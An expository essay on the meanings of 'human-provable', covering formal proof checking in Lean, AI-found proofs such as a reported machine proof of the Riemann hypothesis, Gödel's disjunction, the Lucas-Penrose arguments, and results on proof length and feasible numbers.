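# Human and Machine Access to Formal Proof: What "Human-Provable" Can Mean

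## What it can mean to say that humans can prove something

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement from things the reader already accepts. For most of the history of mathematics, people both wrote and read the proofs. Now AI systems also find proofs of hard theorems, and other programs check those proofs step by step, sometimes before any person has read them. Mathematicians and philosophers disagree about whether humans can then claim to have proved the result. The same question comes up in AI safety, where several proposals rely on people verifying what an AI system produces. Part of the disagreement arises because the phrase "humans can prove" has more than one meaning.

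Two theorems about prime numbers mark the extremes. Euclid's theorem says that there are infinitely many primes. To prove it, take any finite list of primes, multiply them together and add one. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one, so no prime on the list divides it. But every whole number above one has a prime factor, so the list must be missing at least one prime. Srivastava (2026), in *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine*, traces the beauty of the argument to that one construction, and a schoolchild can follow it in a minute. The Riemann hypothesis is a far deeper statement about how regularly the primes fall among the whole numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of it, written with the company's model Claude, that runs to 17,374,215 lines of code for a checking program called Lean. The Lean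 community certified the proof as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Lean community blog, 2026). By then nobody had read it through, which would take about 99 years at one line a minute, eight hours a day, every day.

### Axioms, formal proofs and the programs that check them

A formal system consists of a precise grammar for writing statements, a set of axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and a list of rules for deducing new statements from old ones. Granville (2023), in *Accepted Proofs*, also requires that it be possible to decide in a finite time whether a purported proof obeys the rules, and that the system be consistent, meaning that it never yields both a statement and its negation. A formal proof is a derivation in which every step follows one of the fixed rules, so a machine can check it without understanding what the symbols mean.

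Arithmetic gives a small example. Write S*n* for the number after *n*, so that 1 is short for S0 and 2 is short for SS0. Two axioms govern addition: *a* + 0 = *a*, and *a* + S*b* = S(*a* + *b*). Then

1 + 1 = S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0) = SS0 = 2.

The first and last steps only unfold abbreviations. The second step applies the second axiom, and the third step applies the first. This shows that 1 + 1 = 2 has relative provability, meaning that it follows from the axioms of one stated formal system. Whether a statement is provable can depend on which axioms are chosen. For example, the continuum hypothesis is the claim that no infinity lies strictly between the size of the whole numbers and the size of the real numbers. Granville recounts that the standard axioms of set theory, on which most of modern mathematics rests, can neither prove nor refute it. Adding another axiom may make it provable or refutable.

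Unlike the derivation above, proofs in journals skip routine steps and assume a lot of background. According to what philosophers call the Standard View, such a proof is correct if and only if someone could, with enough work, turn it into a formal one. Defenders such as the philosopher Jody Azzouni argue that this explains why mathematicians agree so readily about which proofs are right. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, reply that this explanation is backwards. Logicians designed formal systems to fit the informal arguments that mathematicians already found good, so the match between the two does not show that formal correctness is what gives a proof its value. They still accept that mathematicians can generally formalise a correct informal proof, and the dispute does not affect the notion of a formal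 proof.

A proof assistant is a program in which people, or AI systems, write statements and formal proofs and have the computer check them. Here is a complete theorem in Lean, a widely used one:

```
theorem one_add_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := by
  rfl
```

The formal statement, which the proof must establish, is between the first colon and `:=`. The proof comes after `by` and here is a single command, `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the principle that a thing equals itself. Lean unfolds the definitions on both sides until each is the second number after zero, and the two match. Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, tries the same command on 2 = 3, and Lean rejects it. But when Abramov adds 2 = 3 as an axiom, Lean accepts a proof that 2 + 2 = 6, because it enforces the rules but leaves people responsible for the axioms.

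Commands like `rfl` are called tactics. Some are elaborate, and any of them may contain bugs, so Lean does not rely on them. Each tactic has to produce a complete proof in a small core language, and a separate small program, the kernel, does nothing but decide whether to accept that proof. The Lean manual explains that a bug in a tactic therefore cannot by itself get a false theorem accepted. *What is the kernel?*, a guide for people writing their own kernels, calls this design the de Bruijn criterion, meaning that one needs to trust the checker to believe a proof but can ignore how it was found. A proof from an erratic AI system can therefore be as good as one from a careful mathematician.

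People still have to trust the kernel, the compiler that turned it into machine code, the hardware that runs it, and the axioms, which together make up the trusted base. Acceptance also covers only the formal statement. The Lean manual expressly leaves it to human judgement whether that statement means what people intended to ask, a property called statement fidelity.

A formal proof can be readable. Lean's home page shows a proof of Euclid's theorem in a few dozen lines, with comments in English. The argument closely resembles the one above. For any number *n*, adding one to the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n* gives a number with a prime factor, and that factor must be larger than *n*.

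### Finding, checking, understanding and knowing

Saying that someone has proved a theorem can mean that they found a proof, checked one, understand why the result holds, or know that it holds. A person who works through Euclid's argument achieves the last three almost at once, and with a little luck might have found the proof themselves. With harder theorems, a person may achieve some of these without the others.

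Finding an answer is often much harder than checking one. Most people would need some time to find the two prime factors of 8,051, but if told that they are 83 and 97, they could check with one multiplication. Granville uses factoring to illustrate this general point, since nobody knows a fast way to factor large numbers, but confirming a proposed factorisation is easy.

People can check a proof without understanding it. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, the number theorist who writes the blog, describes how Anthropic asked him to look at a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His own computer ran out of memory, but the code compiled on a 96-core machine that Anthropic lent him. This was a real check, though it involved reading almost none of the proof. Even people who do go through a proof may not fully understand it. The mathematician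 Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his own proofs, and a team led by Johan Commelin verified it in Lean. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Granville thinks perhaps the most common fear about formal proofs is that a reader could be convinced by every line and still not see the whole.

Understanding is harder to define than the other three, but it has observable signs. Someone who understands a proof can restate it in their own words, point to the hardest step, and guess fairly well whether the method would work on a related problem. Srivastava distinguishes knowing that a theorem is true from knowing why, and argues that readers can't simply be given the second, since each has to rebuild it. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, warn of "odorless"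 proofs, which pass every formal test but teach readers very little. Understanding also comes in degrees, even among results that all come with Lean code. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new results by how "digested" they were. One had a paper written for human readers, another had a paper whose strategy was clear but which still needed to be written up properly, and the last existed only as code.

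A reader can understand much of an argument that would fail a check, and so grasp its idea without having a proof. Klowden and Tao note that one misplaced sign can invalidate a long calculation, but that mathematicians can often fix the error when the strategy behind the calculation is clear.

The least demanding achievement is knowing that a theorem is true. Most people who know that there are infinitely many primes learned it from a teacher or a book. Professionals are often in the same position, since no researcher can personally verify every result, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede hold that mathematics is distinctive because a proof provides a reason to believe that does not depend on anyone's word, since one can in principle check it alone. It is disputed whether a kernel's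 acceptance of a proof provides that kind of reason or is only very reliable testimony.

### Four readings of "human-provable"

The other half of the phrase is "humans". Four readings are in use, and each calls for different evidence.

| Reading | Who the human is | What it idealises away | What evidence bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-principle | Someone with unlimited time and memory who makes no slips | Death, fatigue, forgetting and error | Theorems of logic; philosophical argument |
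| Unaided | Real people with pen, paper and a lifetime | Very little | Results on the length of proofs; the record of what people have managed to read; experiments on checking |
| Tool-assisted | Real people who rely on a checking program they have reason to trust | The remaining risk of a fault in the trusted base | The error record of proof assistants and of formal statements |
| Interactive | A limited checker who can question a stronger prover without trusting it | Lapses in following the procedure | Theorems of complexity theory; experiments with human judges |

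If "human-provable" means provable by a human in principle, humans and machines can prove the same theorems in any fixed formal system. An idealised human could list every string of symbols in order of length, check each one, and eventually find any formal proof that exists. A harder question is whether such a person could also recognise as correct some proofs that no single system captures. Logicians call this wider notion absolute provability.

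On the unaided reading, the length of a proof matters again. Granville asks whether a statement could follow from the standard axioms although every proof of it is too long for any human lifespan. To show that a statement is out of reach for unaided humans, one would have to rule out all short proofs of it. One enormous proof shows only that this proof is not surveyable, meaning that no person can take it in and follow it from beginning to end. A shorter one may turn up. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) reports that five days after Alpöge's release there was a rewrite of the Riemann hypothesis proof with a compact edition of 112,827 lines. At the pace that gave 99 years for the original, the compact edition would take 235 days.

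The tool-assisted reading depends heavily on what counts as a "reason to trust". Someone who has rerun a proof through several kernels written by different programmers has a much stronger reason than someone who has seen the word "verified" in a headline, although both would say that the computer checked the proof.

The interactive reading is the least familiar, but an everyday example can illustrate it. A colour-blind person holds two balls that look identical to them, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls, secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the friend whether they have changed places. A friend who sees no difference can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore give the colour-blind person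 strong reason to believe the claim, even though they still cannot see the difference and have not had to trust the friend. This evidence is probabilistic, so a small chance of error remains, whereas a correct derivation leaves no such chance.

Each of these readings can apply to one person or to a community, and the answers may differ. The original proof of the classification of the finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and Fukui notes that no referee ever read the whole. If it counts as a proof by unaided humans, those humans are a community. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) recounts a 1979 argument by the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis that theorems generally become reliable because many people read, doubt, simplify, teach and use them over time.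 On their account, "provable by humans" primarily describes a community and only indirectly describes its members.

The four colour theorem shows how much the choice of reading of "human-provable" matters. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's proof needed a computer to check nearly two thousand configurations. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that Haken thought a printout of the full proof might take 30,000 pages and doubted that anyone wanted to see it. An idealised human could read all the pages, so the theorem is human-provable in principle. It is also human-provable with tools, since a proof assistant has accepted a formal proof.

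For one unaided person the answer is no, at least with that proof. Anyone with a computer can rerun the cases, but, as *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) observes, no individual mathematician could realistically work through them from beginning to end. Three hundred people could each check a hundred pages of the printout, but if each of them overlooked one error, three hundred errors would go unnoticed.

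On the interactive reading, whether humans can prove something depends on which questions the checker asks. If one case in two thousand is wrong, a checker who picks twenty at random will miss it 99 times out of 100. Complexity theorists have found ways to rewrite a proof so that a single error spoils a large part of it. A few random questions are then enough, if the prover can supply the proof in that form.

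## Gödel's disjunction and what an idealised human could prove

In his 1951 Gibbs lecture to the American Mathematical Society, the logician Kurt Gödel asked what his incompleteness theorems imply about human reason. He had an idealised human in mind, so "human-provable" here means provable by a human in principle. He concluded that either no machine can match what such a human could prove, or there are mathematical truths that even this human could not prove. This conclusion is now known as Gödel's disjunction.

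Antonutti Marfori and Horsten (2019), in *Human-Effective Computability*, treat the ideal mathematician as a community rather than one person. Given enough time, this community draws every logical consequence of what it knows. But it never completes infinitely many steps, and at any moment it knows only finitely many basic principles. It also has no oracle, an imaginary device that supplies correct answers. Without these limits, they argue, the ideal mathematician would differ from real ones in kind and not just in degree.

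### Truths that a formal system misses

The incompleteness theorems apply to every consistent formal system that contains a modest amount of arithmetic. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, or PA. It has axioms for addition and multiplication, along with the principle of induction, by which every whole number has a property if 0 has it and *n* + 1 has it whenever *n* does.

Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, which turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. For any such system F, he could then construct a sentence G that is true exactly when F does not prove G. If F did prove G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, since checking a proof is a finite calculation. But to prove that G has a proof is to prove that G is false, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, G is true but F does not prove it, which is the first incompleteness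 theorem in its simplest form.

F can formalise that reasoning, so it proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved Con(F), the sentence stating that F is consistent, it would prove G, which no consistent system of this kind can do. Therefore no such system can prove its own consistency, which is the second incompleteness theorem.

Con(F) means that no number codes a proof of a contradiction in F. It has the form "every whole number passes this test", where a finite calculation decides whether a given number passes. Logicians call sentences of this form Π₁. If a Π₁ sentence is false, some number fails the test, and even a weak system can refute the sentence by doing the calculation for that number.

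A sentence that one system cannot prove may be provable in another. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, follows Gödel in describing a sequence of increasingly strong systems. PA cannot prove Con(PA), but second-order arithmetic, which also reasons about sets of numbers, can. Third-order arithmetic proves the consistency of second-order arithmetic, and the pattern continues into set theory. Fermat's Last Theorem also shows the difference between relative and absolute provability. It has a proof, so it is absolutely provable, but Cheng (2020), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, knew of no answer to whether PA alone can prove it.

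### Deriving the disjunction

Let T be the set of true sentences of arithmetic, and K the set of absolutely provable ones. Assume that everything in K is true and that K includes basic arithmetic. A "machine" here is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. For every formal system, some machine lists its theorems by the same exhaustive search that an idealised human could use to find proofs. In this debate, "mechanism" is the claim that some machine lists exactly the sentences in K.

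1. Suppose mechanism is true, and let F be a formal system whose arithmetical theorems are exactly K.
2. Everything in K is true, so F is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. It is therefore consistent.
3. By the first incompleteness theorem, some true sentence φ is not a theorem of F.
4. The negation of φ is false, so F does not prove that either.
5. F and K contain the same sentences, so neither φ nor its negation is absolutely provable. No human could settle φ, even in principle.

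Gödel concluded that either mechanism is false or there are absolutely undecidable truths, or both. He added that such a truth could be about something as concrete as whether a certain polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. He believed that mechanism is false and that human reason can settle every such question, but he thought he could establish only the disjunction.

Denying mechanism means claiming that no machine lists exactly K. Some machines could still list truths that humans cannot prove, so the common summary, "the mind outruns every machine", is slightly too strong. The summary is right if there are no absolutely undecidable truths, because K then contains all of T, and every sound machine misses part of T.

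Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact". To test this, Koellner uses a formal system, EAT, which adds principles about truth and absolute provability to PA. EAT has four basic principles about absolute provability. Every truth of pure logic is absolutely provable. If "A implies B" and A are both absolutely provable, so is B. Whatever is absolutely provable is true. And if something is absolutely provable, it is absolutely provable that it is absolutely provable. The logician William Reinhardt proved the disjunction in EAT in 1986.

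These principles make the ideal mathematician extremely powerful. Most truths of pure logic have more symbols than the observable universe has particles. Koellner grants this to help people who want to refute mechanism, because if this notion of absolute provability does not give them what they need, a weaker one won't either.

### Lucas, Penrose and the consistency objection

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorems refute mechanism outright. He reasoned that any consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic has a sentence G that it cannot prove but that we can see to be true, so no machine is equivalent to a human mind. The physicist Roger Penrose made a similar case in 1989.

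The standard objection goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1960. In general, we can see only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and the system proves that conditional too. To go further, a human has to know that the system is consistent.

Koellner used the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open in 2018, to show how hard it can be to tell whether a system is consistent. The logician Georg Kreisel had shown that the hypothesis is equivalent to a Π₁ sentence, R. If R is false, PA can refute it, so adding R to PA as an axiom produces an inconsistent system. If R is true, the enlarged system has only true axioms and is consistent. Knowing that this system is consistent therefore amounts to knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true, which nobody knew until November 2026. The same construction works for every Π₁ sentence, so someone who could always tell whether a system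 is consistent could also tell whether any Π₁ sentence is true, which no machine can do. If Lucas replies that the ideal human has this ability, he assumes what he set out to prove.

Lucas suggested that humans could step outside a system and argue informally that it is consistent. Raatikainen, in *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments*, answers that such arguments do not threaten mechanism if they give less than mathematical certainty. If they do give certainty, Lucas needs proofs that nobody could formalise even in principle, and Gödel's theorems give no reason to believe that such proofs exist. Raatikainen also points out that confidence in consistency varies a lot between systems. Hardly anyone doubts that PA is consistent, but some people have a lingering doubt about second-order arithmetic. There is more room for doubt about standard set theory, and still more when set theorists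 add axioms asserting that enormous infinite sets exist.

Reinhardt and another logician, Timothy Carlson, showed that the gap in Lucas's argument cannot be filled within EAT. Their results concern three versions of mechanism:

| Claim | Consistent with EAT? |
|---|---|
| Some machine lists exactly K | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| The ideal human can know that some machine lists exactly K | Yes (Carlson) |
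| There is a particular machine that the ideal human can know lists exactly K | No (Reinhardt) |

The last claim leads to a contradiction. Suppose the ideal human knew that a particular system F proves exactly what is in K. Since the ideal human also knows that K contains only truths, they could conclude that F is sound and therefore consistent. Con(F) would then be in K, but F cannot prove Con(F), which contradicts the assumption that F proves everything in K. The ideal human could still know that *some* machine fits, much as a person can know that one key on a ring opens a door without knowing which. Gödel recognised this possibility in 1951. He said that such a mind could not completely understand its own functioning and might mistake that inability for boundlessness.

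Here, "know" means to know with mathematical certainty. Raatikainen notes that Gödel's theorems do not rule out someone having good empirical evidence that a particular system matches human mathematical ability.

### Penrose's second attempt

In 1994 Penrose put forward a new argument that does not start from a system already known to be consistent. A mathematician supposes "I am F", meaning that F proves exactly what the mathematician can prove, and tries to derive a contradiction. Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, reconstructs the steps, which in slightly simplified form are these:

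1. If I am F, then F is sound, because what I can prove is true.
2. Let F′ be F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. On the same supposition F′ is sound too.
3. So the Gödel sentence of F′, call it G′, is true, and F′ does not prove it.
4. I have now proved "if I am F, then G′". If I am F, then F proves this as well.
5. F′ has "I am F" as an axiom, so F′ proves G′. This contradicts step 3, so I am not F.

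The argument assumes that whatever is absolutely provable is true, and that whatever one has just proved is absolutely provable. Without restrictions, these assumptions contradict each other. Let S be the sentence "S is not absolutely provable". If S were absolutely provable, it would be true, and so not absolutely provable. Hence S is not absolutely provable. But this is S itself, so we have just proved S, which makes S absolutely provable. Stern credits John Myhill and Richard Montague with making this result precise. Since anything follows from a contradiction, assumptions that lead to one cannot support Penrose's conclusion.

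EAT avoids the paradox by restricting its language. For example, its notion of truth applies only to sentences that do not mention truth. Penrose's argument needs a notion of truth without that restriction. Cheng describes a later system, DTK, in which Koellner provided one. DTK allows sentences about truth and absolute provability to refer to each other, and it treats the paradoxical ones as indeterminate, neither true nor false. The disjunction is still provable in DTK, but Penrose's argument fails there. Koellner also showed that DTK can neither prove nor refute mechanism for arithmetic, and that the same holds for the existence of absolutely undecidable truths of arithmetic.

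These are results about one system, and other principles might settle the matter. Stern constructs a theory in which Penrose's strategy works, but concludes that it works only because of a pathological feature of that theory. Koellner knows of no plausible principle that would decide either half of the disjunction. He concludes that the two halves either have no definite meaning or are about as good examples of absolutely undecidable statements as anyone is likely to find.

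### How new axioms enter

Someone who accepts PA has good reason to accept Con(PA), although PA does not prove it. This step generalises to the reflection principle for a system F, which is the claim that any sentence provable in F is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system cannot prove every instance of its own reflection principle, so accepting the principle means accepting new axioms. Cheng notes that the reflection principle for F, restricted to Π₁ sentences, is equivalent to Con(F).

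People can repeat the step. They start with PA, add the reflection principle for PA, then add the reflection principle for the enlarged system, and so on. After all the finite stages, they combine the systems so far into one and continue from there. Alan Turing studied such progressions in 1939 and proved that every true Π₁ sentence becomes provable soon after the finite stages. Solomon Feferman extended the work in 1962, using a stronger reflection principle to prove that every true sentence of arithmetic becomes provable at some stage.

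Even so, an ideal human might not be able to reach all of T just by reflecting, because they would need to know which descriptions of the stages to trust. Beyond the finite stages, we have to specify each stage with a program that describes how to build up to it, and many programs describe the same stage. To reach a given Π₁ sentence, Turing chose a program with a hidden test of that sentence, which describes a genuine stage only if the sentence is true. Someone who does not yet know whether the sentence is true has no way to tell that the program describes a genuine stage.

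A consistent system can become inconsistent when we add the statement that it is consistent. For example, suppose we add the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA. The new system is consistent, because otherwise PA would prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. But if the new system is consistent, then so is PA, so adding the statement that the new system is consistent contradicts the false axiom. Cheng warns that informal discussions often overlook this. To keep adding consistency statements indefinitely, we need to assume more than the consistency of the starting system, and its soundness is enough.

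Antonutti Marfori and Horsten distinguish systematic growth of this kind from unsystematic growth, which occurs when mathematicians adopt a completely new axiom. Their tentative example is the axiom of choice in set theory, which says that from any collection of non-empty sets one can choose a member of each. They use the distinction to analyse Kreisel's 1972 idea of human-effective computability. Roughly, a function is human-effectively computable if, for every input, the ideal human can find the output and prove informally that it is correct. An informal proof here is one not tied to any particular formal system. Kreisel asked whether a machine can compute every such function.

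The halting problem is to say, for any computer program, whether it eventually stops, and Turing proved that no machine can do this for all programs. Running a program that stops will eventually show that it does, but the fact that a program never stops is a Π₁ truth, which a human would need to prove. Suppose a mathematical community lived forever and discovered a new axiom every year. At each moment it would know only finitely many axioms, and a machine could list everything that follows from them. But the whole infinite sequence of axioms might follow no rule, and it might settle every case of the halting problem. The halting function would then be human-effectively computable in Kreisel's sense, although no machine computes it.

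Antonutti Marfori and Horsten do not find this scenario wholly implausible and see no way to rule it out. They favour the philosopher Stewart Shapiro's stricter definition, which also requires that the ideal human be able to know that every input will get a proved output. The eternal community might never be able to know that. When they model the growth of human knowledge with Feferman's progressions, a machine can compute every function that meets the stricter definition. So the best candidate for a human advantage over every machine is a stream of new axioms that no rule generates and nobody can foresee.

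Which machine we compare the human with also matters. Gödel complained that Turing had ignored how the mind keeps developing. Avron (2020), in *The Problematic Nature of Gödel's Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose's Theses*, thinks that machines can keep developing too, so a fair comparison would be with a robot whose software and memory keep changing as it learns. Avron sees no Gödelian argument against the possibility of a robot with the mathematical abilities of the young Gödel.

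### Is there one ideal human?

All of these results treat K as a single, sharply defined set. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, whom Avron quotes, calls Gödel's talk of "the human mind" "dangerously misleading". Williamson suggests that such talk would work better if all normal humans had the same intellectual competence and differed only through accidental limits on performance. Avron argues that mathematicians differ in more than performance. One may accept a strong axiom of infinity and conclude that set theory with that axiom is consistent, which is a Π₁ sentence about whole numbers. Another doubts the axiom and seems to have no way to know the same sentence. More time would not obviously resolve their disagreement. In Avron's view, the derivation of the disjunction is valid only if K is well defined, and mathematics cannot settle whether it is.

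Shapiro raises the problem that one can have good reason to believe each axiom of a system without having good reason to believe that the whole system is consistent. *A Theorem about Computationalism and "Absolute" Truth* (Charlesworth, 2016) quotes Martin Davis's list of leading logicians, including Frege, Church and Quine, who proposed systems that turned out to be inconsistent. Charlesworth worries that the disjunction requires human reasoning to be perfectly consistent, since every sentence follows from a single contradiction.

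Raatikainen answers this kind of worry by saying that absolute provability is a normative notion, so K contains only truths by definition, whatever mistakes people make.

That deals with the mistakes, but it means nobody can find out what is in K just by looking at what mathematicians accept. Raatikainen also doubts that K has a sharp boundary, because mathematical certainty comes in degrees.

### Only the axioms can make a difference

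These doubts seriously weaken claims about everything that humans could ever prove, but they have much less effect on a more modest claim that doesn't require specifying all of K. If a person accepts certain axioms and a machine derives a theorem from them, an idealised version of that person could follow the same derivation, however long, and accept the theorem. On the in-principle reading, every theorem that a machine derives from axioms humans accept is therefore human-provable.

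For Π₁ sentences, people need to assume even less. Avron points out that if any formal theory proves a Π₁ sentence, then PA plus the axiom that the theory is consistent also proves it. If the sentence were false, the theory could confirm a counterexample by calculation and would therefore be inconsistent. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a Π₁ sentence, so someone who doubts that infinite sets exist can still accept a proof of the hypothesis that uses them, as long as they believe the axioms about those sets are consistent.

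A machine could go beyond the ideal human only by using axioms that the human cannot recognise as true. Raatikainen thinks it quite plausible that some consistent theories are too complex for humans to comprehend, and that one of them might prove everything humans can prove and much more. Corradini and Galvan (2024), in *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, argue that if a machine proves an arithmetical sentence outside K, humans cannot know that the machine's system is consistent. Their proof assumes that a consistent system proves only truths of arithmetic, which holds for Π₁ sentences but not in general. For example, the ideal human can know that PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" is a consistent system, yet it proves a falsehood.

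We can safely draw the slightly weaker conclusion that humans could not know that such a machine's system is *sound*. If they knew it was, they could check the machine's derivation, conclude that the sentence is true, and so have a proof of it themselves. Corradini and Galvan infer that the human mind would have no access to how the machine arrives at its axioms, even though it could follow every step the machine takes from them. The ideal human could still prove that the sentence follows from those axioms, but would have no proof of the sentence itself.

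## Proofs too long to write and too hard to find

Unlike an idealised human, a real person has limited time. On the unaided reading, a theorem can therefore be out of reach because every proof of it is too long, or because a short proof exists but nobody manages to find it. Logicians and computer scientists have proved theorems about both problems.

### Boolos's curious inference

In 1987 the logician George Boolos published a valid argument that nobody could ever write out in full in ordinary formal logic. Ketland (2025), in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, sets out its five premises, which concern a function *f* and a property *D*:

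1. *f*(*n*, 1) = 2.
2. *f*(1, *x* + 1) = *f*(1, *x*) + 2.
3. *f*(*n* + 1, *x* + 1) = *f*(*n*, *f*(*n* + 1, *x*)).
4. 1 has the property *D*.
5. If *x* has the property *D*, so does *x* + 1.

The conclusion is that *f*(5, 5) has the property *D*.

The first three premises make *f* grow extremely fast. They give *f*(1, *x*) = 2*x* and *f*(2, *x*) = 2^*x*, and they make *f*(3, *x*) a tower of *x* 2s, each the exponent of the one below. *f*(4, 3) is 65,536, and *f*(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 2s. A tower of only five 2s has 19,729 digits, and *f*(5, 5) is far larger than *f*(4, 4).

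The obvious derivation starts from premise 4 and applies premise 5 repeatedly, showing that 2 has the property, then 3, and so on up to *f*(5, 5). First-order logic, the usual formal logic, allows general claims about objects but not about sets or properties of objects. Boolos proved that in a standard textbook system of first-order logic, every derivation of the conclusion has at least *f*(4, 4) symbols. No physical device could write that many, so computers can't write out such a derivation either.

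Second-order logic also allows general claims about sets, and there the argument takes a page or two. Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and also contains *x* + 1 whenever it contains *x*. Let N be the set of things that belong to every inductive set. N is itself inductive, and it lies inside every other inductive set. To show that everything in N has some feature, it is therefore enough to show that the things with that feature form an inductive set. The proof then goes as follows:

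1. *f*(1, 1) is 2, which is in N. If *f*(1, *x*) is in N, so is *f*(1, *x* + 1), which is two more. So the first row of *f* never leads out of N.
2. Suppose row *n* never leads out of N. In row *n* + 1 the first value is 2, which is in N. If *f*(*n* + 1, *x*) is in N, the next value comes from applying row *n* to it, so that value is in N too. Row *n* + 1 therefore never leads out of N either.
3. It follows that no row numbered by a member of N leads out of N. Since 5 is in N, so is *f*(5, 5).
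4. By premises 4 and 5, the things with the property *D* form an inductive set. N lies inside it, so *f*(5, 5) has the property *D*.

This proof doesn't require working out *f*(5, 5), because it uses the set N. Ketland divided it into fourteen lemmas, and the proof assistant Isabelle quickly found a proof of each one when given the definitions and the lemma statements. One could get the same effect within first-order logic by adding axioms about sets of the objects in question.

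### Stronger systems and useful lemmas

Gödel had announced a general theorem of this kind in 1936. *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss 2021) states it for neighbouring systems in the sequence PA, second-order arithmetic, third-order arithmetic and so on. Some theorems of the weaker system have much shorter proofs in the stronger one, and no computable function limits how much shorter, even one that grows as fast as Boolos's *f*. Gödel measured length by the number of steps and never published his proof. Other logicians proved the theorem for the number of symbols, and *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss 1994) gave the first publicly known proof for the number of steps.

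A variant of Gödel's sentence G shows how such a gap can arise. Let T be a consistent system that includes arithmetic, and let H be the sentence "T has no proof of H with fewer than a trillion symbols". If T had such a proof, T would be inconsistent, for the same reason as with G, so H is true. T can prove H by checking every string of fewer than a trillion symbols, but every proof of H in T has at least a trillion symbols. A system that proves T consistent can give a far shorter proof by formalising the argument that H is true.

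This also answers Granville's question of whether a statement could follow from the standard axioms of set theory even though every proof is too long for a human lifespan. If T is standard set theory and its axioms are consistent, H is such a statement. People who accept that set theory is consistent can still know that H is true by following the short argument. Humans are unable to prove H only if they must derive it from the standard axioms alone.

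Lemmas can also make proofs much shorter within a single system. The cut rule lets a proof establish a lemma and then use it. Gerhard Gentzen's cut elimination theorem gives a method for turning any first-order proof with lemmas into one without them, but the new proof may be enormously longer. Orevkov (1979), in *Lower bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination*, constructed a sequence of formulas whose proofs with lemmas grow linearly with their position in the sequence, while their proofs without lemmas grow faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. One of these formulas has a 253-line proof with lemmas but needs at least 10^19200 lines in resolution, a method that many automated provers use.

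However, lemmas in first-order logic do not make the proof of Boolos's inference short enough to write out. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) explains that the required lemma is a general claim about properties, which first-order logic cannot express.

### Feasible numbers

Some logicians have asked whether arithmetic should treat numbers such as *f*(4, 4) in the same way as 37. One proposal is to call a number feasible if somebody could actually count up to it or construct it. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (Ladha, Luo and Tian, 2026) recounts the philosopher Michael Dummett's objection that if *n* is feasible, *n* + 1 surely is too, which would make every number feasible.

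In 1971 the logician Rohit Parikh showed that this contradiction does no harm if proofs are kept short. Buss's *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh* describes a theory that adds three kinds of axiom to PA: 0 is feasible, *n* + 1 is feasible whenever *n* is, and some particular enormous number θ is not feasible. The theory is inconsistent, since counting up from 0 eventually proves that θ is feasible. But Parikh proved that if a proof in the theory is short enough compared with θ, and its conclusion does not mention feasibility, then PA proves the same conclusion. People who could write only short proofs would therefore never derive a falsehood about ordinary arithmetic from the theory. Parikh did not allow induction on statements that mention feasibility, since it would show at once that every number is feasible, much as Boolos's set N gives a shortcut to *f*(5,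 5).

θ has to be extremely large, because lemmas are so powerful. Carbone and Semmes (1996), in *Looking from the inside and from the outside*, also assume that sums and products of feasible numbers are feasible. They require a proof to use each intermediate result only once. Repeated multiplication then shows in about *n* lines that 2^*n* is feasible. With the lemma "if *x* is feasible, so is *x*²", about the same number of lines is enough for 2^(2^*n*). A cleverer lemma is that if the *k*th power of every feasible number is feasible, so is the *k*²th power. That is enough for 2^(2^(2^*n*)). When *n* is 5, the three numbers are 32, then 4,294,967,296, then a number with about 1.3 billion digits. Carbone and Semmes point out that as the proofs get shorter, their internal structure gets more complicated, and it becomes harder to extract an explicit construction of the number from them. A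 short proof can therefore still be difficult to unravel.

### The search for a proof

A proof may also be short but hard to find. Suppose we want to know whether a given first-order statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols. We could try every string, but with 50 different symbols there are about 10^170 strings of length 100.

A problem is in the class P if some program solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input, such as its square or cube. A problem is in NP if a program can *check* a proposed solution that quickly. Bounded provability is in NP because a program can check a proof of at most *n* symbols quickly relative to *n* and the length of the statement. It is also NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP.

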